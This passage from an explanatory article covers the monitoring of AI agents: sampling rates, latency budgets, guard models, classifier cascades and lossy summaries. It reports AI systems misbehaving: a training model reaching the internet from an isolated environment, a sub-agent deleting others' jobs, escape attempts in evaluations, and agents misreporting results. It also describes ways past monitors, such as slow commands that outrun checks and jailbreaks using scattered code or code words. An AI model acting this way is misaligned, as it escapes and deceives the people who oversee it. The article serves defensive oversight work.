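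High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only when paging is on. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every workload. OpenAI pages people at any hour for frontier training and only during working hours for other workloads, except internal Codex traffic, for which paging is off. An alert from an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, and more frequent checks would do little to shorten that delay.

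Automatic responses can help when nobody is available to respond to an alert. Some critical alerts already pause the affected workload, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

Besides a replay of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cites a live case from September. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The case shows the system can work quickly during frontier training, where paging is always on. It is weaker evidence about other workloads, and OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates.

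The system's coverage also depends on how capable the model is. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment in which the model uses tools. For somewhat less capable models, it monitors most workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November, monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

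Customers receive a more limited version. It can pause a conversation where the product supports this, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review the flagged cases. In OpenAI's API, the October version covered tool-using requests made through the Responses interface but not through Chat Completions, so a developer's choice of interface could determine whether the monitor examined an agent.

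### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic publishes more detail about its review fractions. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use. The security blog's commentary lists the rates for offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it has happened. In the table, a completion is a model's reply, and a scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent. The values in the last column come from the formula above.

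| Internal traffic | Text the monitor reads | Share reviewed | Bad items needed for a 95% chance of examining one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All | 1 |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% | 11 |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% | 59 |
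| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| All other traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently | 14,978 |

The monitor that reads prompts has a 25% sampling rate, but roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds pass through it at some point, probably because each prompt repeats earlier steps.

Reviewing riskier traffic more heavily makes sense. Suppose a company can review 100 of its 1,000 daily sessions, and 50 sessions have access to customer data. With a uniform sample, each session has a 10% chance of review. If the company instead reviews all 50 sensitive sessions, it can still examine about 5% of the others. This works well if most serious failures occur in the sensitive sessions, but poorly if the company has misjudged where the danger is.

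Anthropic appears to have misjudged how much to sample in at least one area. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind its higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, 10 of 122 runs led to unauthorised actions against real targets. A monitor that sampled whole runs at 0.2% would have a 2% chance of examining at least one of those 10, compared with 94% at 25%. Sampling single requests would give a long run more chances to be selected, but the monitor might read a request from before the harmful action.

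The 0.2% rate covers only part of Anthropic's monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's most-used internal agent platform, an online monitor checks every action before it runs. In August 2026, this monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. The offline system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

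Reviewers' capacity limits the benefit of a higher sampling rate. If Anthropic doubled the rate and its monitors flagged twice as many transcripts, staff who could still read only 50 cases a week would need stricter filters, which might discard real problems. Diario TI reports that METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report found human reviewers already running days behind. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently measure the delay.

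No sampling rate can catch activity that never reaches the monitor. The security blog's commentary describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. The company neither logged the employee's AI use nor monitored it offline, and found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

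These rates describe Anthropic's practice up to mid-July 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For its cybersecurity evaluations, it also added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and blocks them before the tool call runs. For those escape attempts, the relevant rate is now the classifier's detection rate rather than the 0.2%.

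### Google DeepMind's published practice

Google DeepMind has published less about how much it reviews. In June 2026, it proposed measuring monitoring by coverage, ability to detect problems, and response time, as part of a plan for controlling its AI agents. According to Diario TI, a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after they had run, and Google DeepMind used this work to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent.

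The million tasks cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.2% or OpenAI's 5%, because the account does not give the total number of tasks the agents performed. The prototype reviewed everything if that total was a million, but only 0.1% if it was a billion. Most of the flagged events were misunderstandings or excessive zeal on the agent's part. This suggests that human reviewers would spend much of their time on cases without hostile intent, although an overzealous agent can still cause damage.

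Anthropic has described a system for monitoring customer misuse that is much like the combination of probe and AI reviewer Google DeepMind tested for Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that Anthropic's probes examine the model's output as well as the user's input.

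## Keeping checks within a latency budget

A monitor that examines every action can still fail if its result arrives after the damage. Operators can set a latency budget, the longest allowable delay between an event and the response to it, and divide it among the steps involved. The budget is better based on how fast the damage happens than on the speed of the available monitor, since the two are unrelated.

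### Working back from the harm

The latency budget runs from the first sign of trouble a monitor could detect to the last moment when a response would still prevent the damage. If harm builds slowly, a person may have time to step in. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. A response within 10 minutes would have shortened the exposure by more than 90%.

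A moving machine leaves much less time. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 1.1 metres ahead of the delivery robot. The robot travels at v = 1.5 metres a second and its brakes slow it at a = 2.25 m/s², so its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 1.5²/(2 × 2.25) = 0.5 metres

The robot can therefore travel only 0.6 metres before its brakes take hold, which gives it 400 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond check uses half of that time, and the robot moves 0.3 metres before the result arrives.

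The billing agent makes 300 tool calls in 3 hours, or one every 36 seconds on average. If it opens the card file in one call and uploads it in the next, a monitor has about 36 seconds to detect the problem and stop the upload. The table divides both budgets using illustrative figures.

| Step | Delivery robot | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 50 milliseconds to take and read out a camera frame | 2 seconds for the call to finish and the wrapper to save its span |
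| Transport | 20 milliseconds to reach the main computer | 5 seconds, because the software sends spans in batches |
| Judgement | 200 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| Alert | 10 milliseconds to send a stop command | 1 second to notify the agent's software |
| Response | 40 milliseconds for the brakes to take hold | 1 second to block the next call |
| Total | 320 milliseconds | 14 seconds |
| Available | 400 milliseconds | 36 seconds |

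Both plans fit, but the plan for the agent works only because software blocks the next call. An engineer who had to read an alert before blocking it would probably need several minutes. The 36 seconds between calls is an average, so the agent might make its next call after 3 seconds. If a single script opens the file and uploads it, the upload may finish before the monitor receives any record of the call. The operator would then need a check that examines the script before it runs.

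When a budget is too short for any suitable monitor, the operator can sometimes lengthen it by changing the system. At half its speed, the robot needs only 0.125 metres to stop. It could then travel for 1.3 seconds, covering 0.975 metres, before it has to brake. That is more than three times the original budget. A company running an agent can gain time by keeping deleted files for a day or holding outgoing transfers for a few minutes.

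### Inline and background checks

An inline check can prevent damage that would happen instantly, but every action has to wait for it. A 0.4-second check on each of the billing agent's 300 tool calls adds 2 minutes, or about 1%, to the 3-hour session. A 5-second check adds 25 minutes, or about 14%. The operator could limit the slower check to calls that might cause lasting damage. If there were 30 of these, the check would add only 2.5 minutes.

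The same check slows an agent by a larger percentage if the agent acts more often. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a guard model, which is a model that judges whether to allow a piece of text or an action. This one reviews each tool call and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The check took 1.57 seconds per step and the agent took 3.75 seconds, so the check added 42% to the agent's time. The billing agent has 36 seconds between calls, so the same check would add about 8 minutes, or 4%.

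Unnecessary questions can cause more delay than the check itself. In Chen and colleagues' main test, the guard asked the user about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed. At that rate, it would ask about 15 unnecessary questions over 300 harmless tool calls, which would delay the agent by half an hour if the user took 2 minutes to answer each one. The operator can lower the guard's threshold so that it asks less often, but it will then execute more of the actions that need the user's permission, and it already executed 4.96% of those in the test.

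A background check doesn't delay the agent, so it can use a slower and more capable model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner in the background to keep delays low. This monitor reasons about content before judging it, which takes time and computing power. Background checks suit actions the operator can undo, such as editing a file with a saved earlier version, but they come too late for a payment the bank cannot reverse.

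Operators can also combine the two. The billing agent could keep working while 5-second checks run in the background, but wait for all of them to finish before any call that could cause lasting damage. Calls average 36 seconds apart, so the checks would usually be finished already. The dangerous call would still need its own inline check.

### Checks on text as it streams

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A streaming check examines the text as the model writes and stops the reply if it finds a problem. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and the software releases them in blocks of 25 after a 100-millisecond check on each block. The user sees the first words after 0.6 seconds. Each check runs while the model writes the next block, so a 1,000-token reply finishes 0.1 seconds late. If the check waited for the complete reply, the user would see nothing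 for 20 seconds.

The software cannot take back text that the user has already read. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Constitutional Classifiers* with 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They cut off each reply where their output classifier would have stopped it, then had a language model judge the text before the cut. In 117 cases (1.17%), the user would already have received harmful information.

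The system can also be late in stopping a reply that the classifier flagged on time. During an earlier test by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly 95 words, after the classifier had flagged a reply. Operators should therefore test how much text reaches the user, as well as when the classifier flags it.

A streaming check also has to judge a passage without knowing how it ends. "The thieves first disabled the alarm" could begin a news summary or a guide to burglary. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this missing context is why streaming guards often refuse sensitive but harmless content and miss jailbreaks. False alarms are especially disruptive because a single one halts the whole response (*Kelp*, 2025).

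An early stop therefore does not always mean that a monitor is good. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in a sample of 300 responses. Two existing streaming guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop the text before that point, which suggests they were reacting to keywords.

Checking whole sentences gives the monitor a little more context. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its guard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks. Its average false alarm rate was 7.41%, or about one safe response in 13. That would be far too high for a public chatbot, although benchmarks may contain more borderline text than ordinary conversations.

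With agents, streaming checks can save time without this risk, because a tool call has no effect until the model has finished writing it. The monitor can process most of a command as the model writes it, then check the complete command just before it runs. It should wait for the complete command before deciding, because an upload command may end with the address that receives the data.

### How fast current guard models are

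Checks that use fixed rules take almost no time. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured averages of 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds for these checks on an agent's tool calls and memory. Guard models are slower. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 to 68 milliseconds for simple classifiers with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tool-call gateway in *Governed MCP* (2026), which uses a model's token probabilities to judge calls, takes 358 milliseconds. In *Parallax* (2026), a check by Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model on Anthropic's servers, took a median of 2.1 seconds.

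| Check | Delay per check | Time for 300 checks at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.11–0.26 milliseconds | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| Simple classifiers, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 29–68 milliseconds | 9–20 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 on a data-centre graphics chip | 0.15 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Gateway that reads token probabilities | 0.36 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| Llama Guard 3 on a desktop processor | 0.85–1.14 seconds | 4–6 minutes |
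| Guard model that explains its decisions | 1.57 seconds | 8 minutes |
| General-purpose model over a network | 2.1 seconds | 10 minutes |

Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, appears twice because Chen et al. and *Governed MCP* tested it on different hardware. It was at least five times slower on the desktop processor, so a published delay is hard to interpret unless the hardware is also reported.

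The length of the guard's answer also affects latency. The guard model that Chen and colleagues trained has half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3, but it took ten times as long on the same chip. It writes 78 tokens on average, including its reasons, compared with 3 for Llama Guard 3. The guard gives its decision before the final explanation, so the software could release or block the call at that point and store the explanation when it arrives, without counting that text toward the latency budget.

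Faulty software can affect latency more than all of these differences. The small classifier in *Parallax* took a median of 1.9 seconds, although models of its type typically need 10 to 50 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from starting the software that runs the classifier.

A strict time limit can also force an operator to accept a less accurate model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks the requests and replies of Uber's customer-facing agents. The team wanted 90% of guard-model calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet this target because of network and serving delays, so it compared models that Uber could run itself.

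| Model | Median delay | Legitimate requests blocked | Adversarial requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 milliseconds | 33–51% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (selected) | 95 milliseconds | 0–1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 milliseconds | 1–4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 milliseconds | 7–15% | 7% |

Uber rejected Qwen3-VL-30B because it was too slow, and the faster model it selected approved twice as many adversarial requests. An 8-billion-parameter model was even slower than Qwen3-VL-30B. The selected model has 30 billion parameters but runs faster than the 8-billion-parameter model because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

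Uber then made the selected model faster by limiting its answer to a single token and by processing the fixed instructions, about 93% of each prompt, once and reusing the result. In later load tests, median latency was 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network and application delays. The guard doesn't examine tool calls made between the request and the reply, so it would not stop the billing agent from opening a file.

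### The slowest 1% of checks

Suppose 99% of the billing agent's checks take 0.2 seconds and 1% take 20 seconds, perhaps because the server is busy. The mean is

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.398 seconds

This is almost the same as the 0.4 seconds used earlier, but no single check takes 0.4 seconds. A 300-call session has three slow checks on average, and they account for half of the 2-minute delay. The chance of at least one slow check is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%.

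If the agent's software stops waiting after 10 seconds, nearly every session will therefore include a call that the monitor never judged. The operator must decide in advance how to handle these calls. Blocking them allows an overloaded monitor to stop all work, but letting them through means an agent or attacker could avoid a check by making it slow, for example with an extremely long command. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read ordinary project files without the monitor's result, but require one before it sends or deletes anything.

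For the robot, the mean is even less useful. If it runs 10 checks a second, the slowest 1% occur once every 10 seconds on average. If these slow checks take 600 milliseconds and the rest take 100, the mean is 105 milliseconds, but the robot travels 0.9 metres during each slow check. The fast checks before and after don't protect a child who steps out during a slow one. The robot therefore needs a simple rule that applies the brakes if no result arrives within 200 milliseconds.

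A budget should state what share of checks must meet it. Uber's 90% target allows one call in ten to be late. Each exchange involves a check on the request and another on the reply, so if 10% of calls were late and the delays were independent, 19% of exchanges would have at least one late check.

Averages can also hide a system approaching its limit. When Pal and colleagues raised the load on one chip from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median delay rose by only 6 milliseconds. The 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds and passed 100 at 30 requests a second. As with the queues described earlier, some requests were probably waiting behind others even though the chip still had spare capacity.

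### Cascades

In a cascade, a fast check examines every item and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. This gives an operator some of the slow check's accuracy without running it every time.

Suppose the system handles N items. The cheap check costs c1 per item and the expensive check costs c2. If the cheap check passes on a fraction f, the total cost is N·c1 + f·N·c2. Dividing by N gives the mean cost per item:

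c1 + f·c2

The formula also works for delays. If the cheap check takes 0.05 seconds, the expensive one takes 5 seconds and f is 5%, the mean delay is 0.3 seconds. This adds 1.5 minutes to the billing agent's session, compared with 25 minutes if every call went through the expensive check.

However, no call takes 0.3 seconds, because 95% take 0.05 seconds and the rest take 5.05. *Gate AI* (2026), a supplier's evaluation of its own product, shows the same pattern. The median delay is 53 milliseconds and the 90th percentile is 60, but the 95th is 571, because about 10% of requests go to a slower stage. A buyer who saw only the 90th percentile would not know about that stage, though it would handle about 30 of the billing agent's 300 calls.

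The slow check cannot correct the fast check's misses because it receives only the items the fast check flags. If the fast check catches 90% of bad items and the slow check catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Even a perfect slow check would raise this only to 90%. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, so a cascade that relied on it would catch at most 1% of them. OpenAI also passes on a random sample of the unflagged items, but this recovers only a small share of the misses.

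False alarms are easier to control, because the cascade blocks an item only if both checks flag it. If the fast check flags 10% of harmless items and the slow one flags 1% of those, the cascade blocks 0.1% of harmless items. The operator can therefore make the fast check very sensitive and accept running the slow one more often. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, capping the share of items passed on is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty to each one. The operator can then weigh the errors that a lower threshold prevents against the added penalty.

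The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, described earlier, passes on only the cases where the probe is uncertain. This saves more computation, but the probe's most confident errors are never rechecked, whether they are false alarms or misses. One version used about a fiftieth of the computation needed to run Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything. The probe itself uses almost none, so the formula implies that it passed on about 2% of the items.

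### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers show how large the savings can be. In the original version, published in January 2025, one classifier read each request and another read the reply as it streamed, with no cascade. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to *Exstill*, the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They increased computation by 23.7%.

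Sharma and colleagues estimated this figure from token prices and the average length of 1,000 real conversations, assuming that the classifiers read complete replies. It does not measure delay. Classifiers that run on separate machines alongside the model can be expensive but add little waiting time.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers later found new ways around the classifiers. Some made a forbidden question look harmless by scattering it across the functions of a computer program, and others told the model to use code words so that its reply looked harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This used 50% more computation than the older pair, so Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

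| System | Cost relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities that testers found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

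The cascade formula shows why the probe saved so much compute. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger one uses 1 unit per item, the mean is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on less traffic would have saved little, so Anthropic needed a way to screen everything with less compute.

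A probe needs less computation than a separate model because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the next check. If the probe's own computation is counted as zero, the mean computation is 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the measured saving.

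The probe can be sensitive because its alarms do not block anything on their own. It passes the exchanges it flags to the larger classifier, and fewer than one in 100 of them ended in a refusal. The system combines the two scores for every flagged exchange. This performed better than either the probe or the classifier alone because they make different mistakes.

There is strong evidence for the reduction in computation but weaker evidence for better protection. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.6 in 198,000, which would be worse than the rate measured for the older pair. Testers' rules and rewards also differed for some of the systems. Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions.

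The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, against 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system. They compare it instead with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them.

### Fast and slow checks for robots

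Guards for robots vary even more in speed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much processing time several guards added to safe tasks in a simulator. The figures are averages per task, and a task can involve many checks.

| Guard | How it decides | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 seconds |
| Llama Guard and EM-BGuard | One call to a fine-tuned model per check | 0.12–0.60 seconds |
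| RoboGuard | A language model adapts safety rules to each scene | 7.59 seconds |
| MADRA | Several model calls debate each instruction | 9.72 seconds |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every movement before it happens | 22.81 seconds |

An operator can run some of the slow guards before the robot moves. If the delivery robot waits 10 seconds at the depot while a guard like MADRA checks its instructions, the customer will hardly notice. RoboSafe's delay is harder to avoid because it occurs throughout the task.

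A fast check and a slow one can work together while the robot is moving, but the fast check must be able to stop the robot without waiting for the slow one. Sentinel, the robot monitor described earlier, similarly divides the work between a calculation and a vision-language model.

The slow check can still help if the robot keeps enough room to stop. Suppose the delivery robot's fast check detects an unfamiliar object 6 metres ahead, and a language model has to decide whether the robot can safely go around it. The robot needs the last 0.5 metres for braking, so at 1.5 metres per second it has about 3.7 seconds, which is enough for a 3-second check but not a 5-second one. If the robot slows to half speed as soon as the fast check flags the object, it has about 7.8 seconds, which is enough for the 5-second check.

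## What is lost when behaviour is summarised

The billing agent's own text and the output of its tools come to about 700,000 tokens, which would take a person roughly 35 hours to read. An engineer with ten minutes needs a summary, and a language model also needs one if the text exceeds its context window. Operators also summarise numerical records, usually as averages.

### Means, percentiles, histograms and counts

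Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in an hour. Ninety-nine take 1 second each and one takes 201 seconds, perhaps because it uploads a large file. The total is 300 seconds, so the mean is 3 seconds. The mean would also be 3 seconds if every call took 3 seconds, so an engineer who sees only the mean can't tell the two cases apart.

| Summary | One slow call | Every call takes 3 seconds | Question it can answer |
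|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | How much time did the calls take in total, given their number? |
| Median | 1 second | 3 seconds | How long does a typical call take? |
| 99th percentile | 1 second | 3 seconds | What is the longest time among the fastest 99%? |
| Maximum | 201 seconds | 3 seconds | Was any call extremely slow? |
| Count above 10 seconds | 1 | 0 | How many calls broke a 10-second limit? |
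| Histogram | 99 below 2 seconds, 1 above 100 | 100 between 2 and 5 seconds | Roughly how many calls fell in each range? |

If one call in 100 is slow, the 99th percentile misses it because the other 99 calls are faster. The maximum captures it, but one faulty timestamp would change the maximum just as much. A histogram is often a good choice for durations, since ten ranges need only ten numbers however many calls there are. However, the choice of ranges limits what people can learn from it later. If one range runs from 2 to 10 seconds, nobody can tell how many calls took more than 5 seconds.

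Operators also need to combine summaries from different hours. They can add counts and histograms, and the day's maximum is the largest hourly maximum. To combine means, they need the number of calls in each hour. If 100 calls in one hour average 3 seconds and 10 calls in the next average 30, the overall mean is 5.5 seconds, but averaging the two means gives 16.5. The daily 99th percentile can't be calculated from the hourly ones, even if the operator knows how many calls each hour had.

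An average across several systems may describe none of them. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven AI monitors on agent sessions of different lengths. When the monitors had enough information to find the problem, their average performance declined smoothly as sessions grew longer. But two of the seven fell from near-perfect to barely better than chance, and nothing in their results on short sessions predicted this. An operator who relied on the average could choose one of those two for long sessions.

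The best summary depends on how the harm happens. If a delivery robot passes 499 people at 2 metres and one at 5 centimetres, the mean distance is 2.00 metres to the nearest centimetre. The minimum would reveal the near miss, but the operator would still need the original record to find out when and where it happened.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on every kind of summary. Let X be the system's behaviour, Y the record of it, and Z a summary that a person or program makes from Y alone. The data-processing inequality is

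I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much, on average, learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The inequality means the summary cannot contain more information about the behaviour than the record did.

Suppose the billing agent opens one of eight files, each equally likely, and four of them contain customer data. Identifying one file out of eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so a record of the file's name provides 3 bits. A summary that records only whether the file contained customer data provides 1 bit, because it halves the number of possibilities.

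The inequality follows from two ways of adding up the information that Y and Z together provide about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Because Z comes only from Y, it adds nothing for someone who knows Y, and I(X;Z|Y) is zero. This leaves

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) = I(X;Y|Z)

Mutual information is never negative, so the record provides at least as much information as the summary. The difference, 2 bits in the example, is what an engineer could still learn from the record after reading the summary.

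A more capable model can't recover those 2 bits from the summary. It could guess which of the four customer files the agent opened, but it would be right only 25% of the time. The inequality assumes that whoever wrote the summary had no other evidence about the session. If the writer also read the operating system's log, that log is part of Y.

The same limit applies when behaviour is recorded. In another condition of *The Oversight Gap*, each transcript was equally likely whether or not the problem was present, so the transcripts contained no information about it. The monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3%, about the same as guessing, whether a session had 2 turns or 64.

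### Questions that nobody asked in advance

A summary can discard almost all of a record and still keep all the information the record holds about a particular question. If Q is the answer to that question, Y is the full record and Z is the summary, this happens when the mutual information I(Q;Z) equals I(Q;Y). Statisticians then call the summary sufficient for Q. For example, a count of failed tool calls is sufficient for determining how many calls failed.

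A summary that answers one question may be useless for the next. Suppose a company's summary of each session contains only the number of calls, the number of failures and the final test result, which is enough for a weekly reliability report. Two months later, the company learns that one of its tools had been sending customer data to the wrong server. It now needs to know which sessions used the tool and what they sent, but the summaries contain neither. If it has deleted the original logs, it may have to treat every session as affected.

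Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logging concludes that the depth of analysis should depend on its purpose. Finding out which agent was responsible for a failure takes less detail than explaining how an early mistake spread through plans, messages and tool calls until the task failed. If an operator replaces the log with a summary and the purpose later changes, the summary may lack the detail needed.

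### Summaries of summaries

Large monitoring systems often summarise in stages. A program might summarise each step, then each hour, then the whole session. If each stage keeps a particular detail with probability 0.8 and the losses are independent, the detail reaches the final summary with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

About half of such details are lost across the three stages, even though each stage looks fairly reliable. Keeping 95% of them would require each stage to keep about 98.3%.

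In practice, losses at different stages are rarely independent. A striking detail that survives the first stage may be very likely to survive the others, which would bring its overall chance of survival closer to 80%. The chance for a dull detail may be below 51%, because each later stage has to fit more material into the same space. For example, a file name that looks unimportant in an hourly summary is even less likely to appear in a monthly one.

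### Session summaries for reviewers

Anthropic used two stages of summaries to monitor computer use, a feature it launched in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the website or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that scores each request separately can't distinguish the two, because the individual requests look the same.

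In the first stage, a language model reduces each request and its result, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. In the second stage, a model typically reads hundreds of these summaries from one user and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm classification, which helps decide what people should review, and cites representative interactions so that reviewers can check its conclusions. The system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically mention.

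Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals. Including summaries with minor deficiencies, they rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. At 98%, about six of the summaries in a report based on 300 interactions would lack something important. A click farm would still be visible in that report, but a single serious act might be in one of those six summaries.

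The second-stage reports are harder to evaluate. Reviewers first read a report and, if they agreed that it indicated misuse, checked the cited interactions and a random sample. This process is good at exposing false alarms but provides weaker evidence about misuse that the reports omitted.

The length of a summary also limits what it can contain. A 500-token summary of the billing agent's whole session has fewer than two tokens for each of the 300 tool calls, and a file name alone may take five. Even the best model would have to leave out most of the commands.

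### Clio and summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations from many users at once. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, it works in four main steps:

1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. A program turns one of these descriptions, such as the topic, into a list of numbers and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
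3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group, based on a sample of its conversations.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones.

Analysts can then explore the groups without reading anyone's conversations. In an example run, processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Clio can reveal patterns that nobody would find by reading one conversation at a time. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts generating search engine spam, and then banned them.

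Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio measures common uses accurately, but the test didn't measure how often Clio preserves something that happened only twice.

To protect privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that is too small or comes from too few accounts. If three people out of a million users tried to plan the same unusual crime, their conversations would either form a group too small to keep or be absorbed into a larger one. Clio is therefore a poor tool for finding a single dangerous session, and Anthropic combines it with systems that examine individual users.

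*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025), a later system from Google, replaces Clio's practical privacy measures with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. In each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone.

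Differential privacy limits how much one conversation can change the result. For any possible output, with a small allowance δ,

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The operator chooses ε, and smaller values give more privacy. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and the output would include a warning about card theft 1% of the time without the billing agent's conversation. Including that conversation could raise the rate to at most 2.7%, so the operator can't rely on the output to detect a single bad session. An operator who needs to find such sessions has to examine them separately, under strict access rules.

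### Summaries of reasoning and agents' own reports

Providers also summarise the reasoning text that customers receive. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's models return the full text, a summary or nothing, and that some of the most capable return nothing by default. OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that summaries of Claude's reasoning were about a fifth as long as the originals, and that one covered only the closing remarks about the answer's format. If the billing agent mentions the card file in one sentence of its reasoning, the summary a customer receives may omit it.

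Agents also summarise their own work when they finish a task, so the system that may have failed writes the account. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts by agents at research tasks and concluded that many kinds of failure cannot be seen in the final report. An agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that, according to its logs, it never ran. A reviewer can find these failures only by comparing the report with the code and the logs.

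### Compaction

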